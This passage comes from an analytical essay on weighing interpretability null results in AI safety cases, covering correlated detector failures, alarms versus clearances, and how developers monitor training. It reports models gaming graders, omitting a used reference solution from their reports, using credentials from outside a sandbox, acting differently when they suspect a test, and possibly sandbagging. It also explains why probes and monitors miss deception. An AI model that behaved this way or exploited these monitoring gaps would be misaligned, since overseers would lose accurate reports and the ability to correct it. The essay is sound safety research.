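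The check uses requests that people have already labelled as harmful and that the model already recognises, so it leaves open whether the model would recognise other harmful requests. A new kind of dangerous request, such as an unfamiliar laboratory protocol, may not activate the refusal direction at all. To test this, researchers need new examples of the harms in question, and they need to measure how the model represents harmfulness as well as refusal.

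In these studies, researchers put a harmful request in a single prompt and look at the reply, so the results don't cover long tasks. An agent that works for hours may receive a harmful project in pieces that each look harmless, or come across a harmful instruction in a file it reads. Refusal can also depend heavily on the format of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left out the markers that normally follow a user's message, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful instructions instead of 96%. An agent makes many of its decisions after a tool's output rather than directly after a user's message, and a direction that works at the end of a chat prompt may not work as well there.

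Refusal is also a response to what other people ask for. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that searched for credentials was carrying out a harmless request to fix a bug, so it had nothing to refuse at the outset. A model with aims of its own could hide flaws in the code it writes and still turn down every request for help with a weapon. Refusing would even help it pass safety tests. An intact refusal direction would therefore be about as likely in a model with such aims as in one without them, so the likelihood ratio for this danger is close to 1.

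## Combining bounded claims in a safety case

A realistic safety case would cite many bounded internal claims alongside behavioural tests and other evidence, rather than rely on a single latent staying inactive. The developer would expect the combined evidence to be stronger than any single item, but how much stronger depends on whether all the items could be wrong for the same reason.

### Adding a second null result

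The feature in the earlier worked example stays silent in 95% of safe models and 74.8% of dangerous ones. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.27, which lowers a 10% chance of danger to about 8%. Suppose a second feature has the same error rates and is also silent. What it adds depends on how it behaves in models where the first feature was already silent:

```
combined ratio = 1.27 × P(second silent | safe, first silent)
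                        / P(second silent | dangerous, first silent)
```

If the two features' errors are unrelated, the second factor is also 1.27, so the combined ratio is 1.61 and the chance of danger falls to 6.4%. If the features share every failure, the second is inactive whenever the first is. Both probabilities are then 1, so the combined ratio stays at 1.27.

Most pairs of features fall in between. In the worked example, 50 of 100 dangerous models had a disposition that no test brought out, and two features read on the same tests would both miss those 50. Each would catch about half of the other 50, so if their remaining errors are unrelated, both would miss about 12. Both features are therefore silent in 90% of safe models and about 62% of dangerous ones, a ratio of 1.45.

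Researchers can use positive controls to measure how often two detectors miss the same cases. Suppose each detector misses 20 of 100 known lies. If the misses were unrelated, about 4 lies would escape both. If 16 escape both, the pair detects 84 lies, only 4 more than either detector alone, and a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would wrongly claim 96.

### A ceiling on the combined evidence

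If a dictionary does not represent the dangerous behaviour at all, none of its latents can detect it. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this. The probability that every latent stays inactive in a dangerous model is then at least 0.3, however many latents there are. In a safe model, that probability is at most 1. The combined likelihood ratio in favour of safety therefore can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, so finding every latent inactive can't lower a 10% chance of danger below about 3.2%.

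The table shows how quickly the evidence approaches this ceiling. It assumes that there are no false alarms and that, when the dictionary works, each latent independently detects 25% of dangerous models.

| Silent latents | Combined ratio | Chance of danger | Ratio if the developer ignores the shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 8.4% | 1.21 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 4.9% | 2.62 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 3.6% | 6.85 |
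| 20 | 3.31 | 3.2% | 46.9 |

A developer who treated the twenty latents as independent would put the chance of danger at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the correct figure.

The 30% is invented, but whole dictionaries do miss concepts. Anthropic could not use sparse autoencoders to measure whether a version of Claude Mythos 5 was aware during training of how its work would be graded. Using a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, it often found such awareness in some coding environments, and probes supported the finding. Anthropic suspects that either the dictionaries lacked the right features or its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. In either case, another hundred inactive latents, interpreted in the same way, would not have been evidence that the model was unaware of its grader.

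Lowering the chance of danger from 10% to 1% requires a combined ratio of at least 11. Given the ceiling, the chance that everything fails together can be at most 9%. Better dictionaries alone may not be enough. If half of all dangerous models behave well in every test, no set of detectors that respond only to actual misbehaviour can exceed a ratio of 2 on those tests.

### What makes results more independent

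A different method can expose a failure that a whole dictionary shares, as it did for grader awareness. But different methods can also share failures. Anthropic read its probes on the same 50 tokens per episode as the description tool. This made the two easy to compare, but both would have missed anything the model represented only at other tokens.

Reading another layer helps if the model represents a concept in only part of the network. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. If a concept isn't represented at that layer, none of the autoencoder's latents can respond to it. But readings from neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent, because layers pass much of their content along the residual stream.

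The text used to train the dictionary matters because a dictionary trained with a new random seed may find latents that the first one missed, but it can't learn a concept that hardly occurs in that text. The examples researchers use to choose and test their detectors also matter. If they choose both a probe and a latent for responding to lies in role-play, both may fail on a lie that the model tells without being instructed to.

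A different team may question assumptions that the developer takes for granted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want). One premise was that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. The reviewers found counterexamples, including a faulty 2024 CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. But if a new team uses the developer's dictionary and tests, its results will have the same gaps.

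Behavioural tests and internal readings differ more from each other than two dictionaries do, but they can fail for the same reason. If a model behaves honestly because it recognises a test, the testers see no lie and the deception feature correctly stays inactive, so both null results have a single cause. This may be a growing problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, compared with Anthropic's other recent models, Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often voice a suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability. Of these, the internal transcripts are probably the least affected, because they come from real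 work inside the company rather than tests.

### What a claim can do in a safety case

How much a bounded claim matters depends on its place in the argument. It matters most when the argument fails if the claim is false. DeepMind's case includes such a claim, although it concerns abilities rather than features. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If a model can cause severe harm without stealth, the argument fails even if Gemini does poorly on stealth tests.

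The other half of the argument is stronger, because it holds if the model lacks either ability. If each claim of inability has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But that chance could be as high as 10% if one cause, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests, would make both wrong.

An inactivity claim is usually too weak to be a necessary step in a safety case. If there is a 60% chance that a deception feature's inactivity means the model told no lies, a case that depends on this inference has at most a 60% chance of being sound.

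A claim can instead corroborate other evidence, so that the case becomes weaker without it but does not collapse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses its alignment assessment in this way. It claims that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be present across many contexts without Anthropic knowing. Four subclaims support this:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
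- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the alignment assessment, a kind of assessment that includes interpretability work.

None of the four subclaims is enough to support "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on their failing for different reasons, and those reasons may overlap. If Anthropic's view of its earlier models comes partly from similar assessments, a kind of misalignment that those assessments can't detect would weaken both the first and last subclaims.

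Bounded claims are better supported when developers use them to check that a known failure has not returned, because past incidents can serve as positive controls. Anthropic has a suitable method. It took transcripts in which versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and final models continue from there. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. If developers also measured a feature's activation at the same point, they could check whether a new model repeats the bad action and whether the feature still fires when it does. A pass would cover only the kinds of failure the developers had already recorded.

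Internal claims can also help interpret a behavioural check of this kind. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model contained. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also suspects a test most often, so some of the improvement could come from recognising the scenarios. A reliable internal measure of that recognition would help show how much of the improvement it accounts for.

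### Alarms and clearances

A feature can also serve as an alarm, which tells people where to look. This needs much weaker evidence than clearing a model does. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and that a feature flags 1,000 transcripts, including 10 of the 20. One in 100 flagged transcripts is bad, compared with one in 5,000 overall. In the transcripts that it didn't flag, the rate is still about one in 10,000. Firing multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 50, while silence only halves them:

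```
firing:   P(fires | bad) / P(fires | harmless)    = 0.5 / 0.0099  ≈ 50
silence:  P(silent | harmless) / P(silent | bad)  = 0.99 / 0.5    ≈ 2
```

If the researchers reduced false alarms to one in a million harmless transcripts, the first ratio would rise to 500,000, but the second would still be about 2. Reducing false alarms doesn't lower the miss rate, which limits how much the absence of an alarm can reassure us.

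A false alarm also does less harm than a false clearance. It wastes the time someone spends reading a transcript, whereas a false clearance could lead to the release of a dangerous model, so clearance requires a much lower remaining risk. A one in 100 chance of serious misbehaviour is enough to justify reading a transcript, but the same chance of catastrophe is far too high to release a model.

An alarm also gives investigators something to check. While monitoring the training of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a probe for feeling bored had flagged a coding transcript. The model had found the reference solution in the project's history, used it, and left this out of its final report. The task had not forbidden consulting the solution, but the model's reasoning showed that it knew its work would be graded. The probe's label had little to do with what the model had done, but the flag led investigators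 to a transcript that revealed the problem. When a mislabelled feature does not activate, investigators have no flagged transcript to read, so they don't discover that the label is wrong.

### How Anthropic monitors training

Anthropic's monitoring during training uses features mainly as alarms. Its methods changed considerably between two system cards published two months apart:

| | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
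|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Features from one sparse autoencoder | Probes |
| Concepts | Reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness, distress | Dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions, evaluation awareness |
| Coverage | Periodic samples of transcripts from post-training | Every transcript for most of post-training |
| Direct training signal | Never | Never |

Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for a preset list of concepts, and added features that researchers had noticed in individual transcripts. In one transcript above Anthropic's 99th-percentile threshold, flagged by a feature for strategic manipulation, the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria and eventually found them.

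The wider coverage for Mythos 5 reduces the risk that a rare episode falls outside the sample. Concepts that the probes fail to detect would still go unnoticed, however many transcripts are checked.

Anthropic never used the activations or probe scores as a direct training signal, the same rule that its 2024 sketch relied on. But for both models it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, and these repairs affect what the developer can conclude when the monitoring later finds nothing. Suppose that 100 training environments teach bad habits and that the monitoring can detect 30 of them. After the developer fixes those 30, the monitoring can't detect any of the other 70. The model is safer, but finding nothing is no longer evidence about the problems that remain. To find those, the developer needs a detector that wasn't used to guide the repairs.

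### When claims expire

A reading from one checkpoint remains true of that checkpoint, but it becomes less relevant as the developer trains the model further. In Mythos Preview, the causal effects of features often changed during post-training, and Anthropic found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activation shifted. Developers therefore can't assume that a claim about a feature still holds because the feature's typical activation has hardly changed.

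Suppose a detector misses 10% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Getting no alarm is then 10 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If there is a 20% chance that later training has stopped the detector from ever raising an alarm, the probability of no alarm with a dangerous model rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 3.6. Rerunning the positive controls on the new checkpoint could restore most of the lost evidential value.

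Evidence can already be out of date when a model is released. Anthropic analysed the internals of early versions of Mythos Preview, and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent the final version's. External testing can have the same problem. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

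New models also come out more often than full risk assessments. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It published the card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept its misalignment risk rating at "low", citing the August risk report. Applying a general conclusion to a similar model may be reasonable, but claims about individual features need new measurements on each new model.

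New evidence can also overturn a conclusion even when the model has not been retrained. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it gave a higher risk rating in its August report because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a safety margin to account for test results going out of date. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of testing will also lack the dangerous capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the safety case says are missing. It recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A bounded internal claim could include a similar condition, such as expiring after any further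 training or as soon as the feature does not activate during a confirmed case of deception.

### Evidence that reassures without informing

Safety researchers use the term "probative blindness" for activities that increase people's confidence in a system more than their knowledge of its safety. Long lists of null results can easily have this effect. A safety case that reports 200 inactive latents looks more thorough than one that reports ten, even if all 200 come from a dictionary that can't represent the danger.

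*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a related failure called "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. The paper, written by people who work in safety assurance, criticises AI safety cases for presenting a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it before deployment. It contrasts this with aviation, where the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash would not be enough.

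By this standard, monitoring that leads a developer to change the training is better evidence of careful development than a null result just before release. These changes make the detector less useful as a final check, so the developer has to count them as part of development and find another detector for the final test.

Developers can guard against probative blindness by writing down, before they check whether the feature fires, what they would do if it did. If they would release the model anyway, the fact that the feature didn't fire can't be a reason for the release. They also need a positive control to show that the feature could have fired.

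Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether evidence affects a decision. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument could not establish whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but that its final risk ratings are "a function of vibes", while tentatively agreeing that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is still low.

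Calculating likelihood ratios does not solve this problem by itself, because many of the inputs are guesses. Two of DeepMind's reviewers tried a related method, estimating how much more likely each test result would be if the claim it supports were true. This helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the numbers directly useful. The same is probably true of the figures here, which are mainly useful for getting people to ask which results could fail together.

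### One layer of defence or a highly reliable check

Researchers also disagree about how much to expect from interpretability as it improves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability that it is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a sophisticated deceptive model could give whatever answers its testers want, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Some people go further and consider interpretability the only path to reliable safeguards.

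Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote one of the studies of self-repair, once believed both versions and now rejects both. He accepts that behavioural testing has deep flaws but thinks interpretability's flaws are comparably deep. Its tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring their progress. Models may also contain a long tail of messy special-purpose mechanisms. He guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the cleaner part of a model, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to make its computations hard for these tools to read. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

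Nanda therefore sees interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Probes that take little compute could run on everything and pass suspicious cases to checks that need more compute, such as another model reading the transcript. Researchers could also use steering to improve behavioural tests, by making a model less likely to act as if it were being tested. He thinks even a method less accurate than the existing ones adds something if it makes different mistakes.

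Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 dangerous models. Detector A catches 70, but only 2 of those are models the tests missed. Detector B catches 30, including 12 that the tests missed. Adding A to the tests brings the total to 82, and adding B brings it to 92. A developer who ranked the detectors by how many models each catches alone would choose A, even though B adds more to the tests.

Both positions support further work on interpretability, and neither treats existing tools as sufficient. They differ over whether the remaining errors can become rare enough for developers to rely on an internal check in the highest-stakes cases. Nanda doubts this for systems far more intelligent than humans, unless there is a major breakthrough, but he isn't very confident. He thinks large numbers of AI systems doing research could find methods nobody can foresee.

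He tentatively suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. A comparable standard for a detector would be to miss at most one dangerous model in 1,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent positive controls with no misses, by the 3/n rule for silent samples. Those controls would also have to resemble the deception that developers fear. Developers have very few genuine examples of that, so a future detector could be reliable enough long before anyone could demonstrate it.
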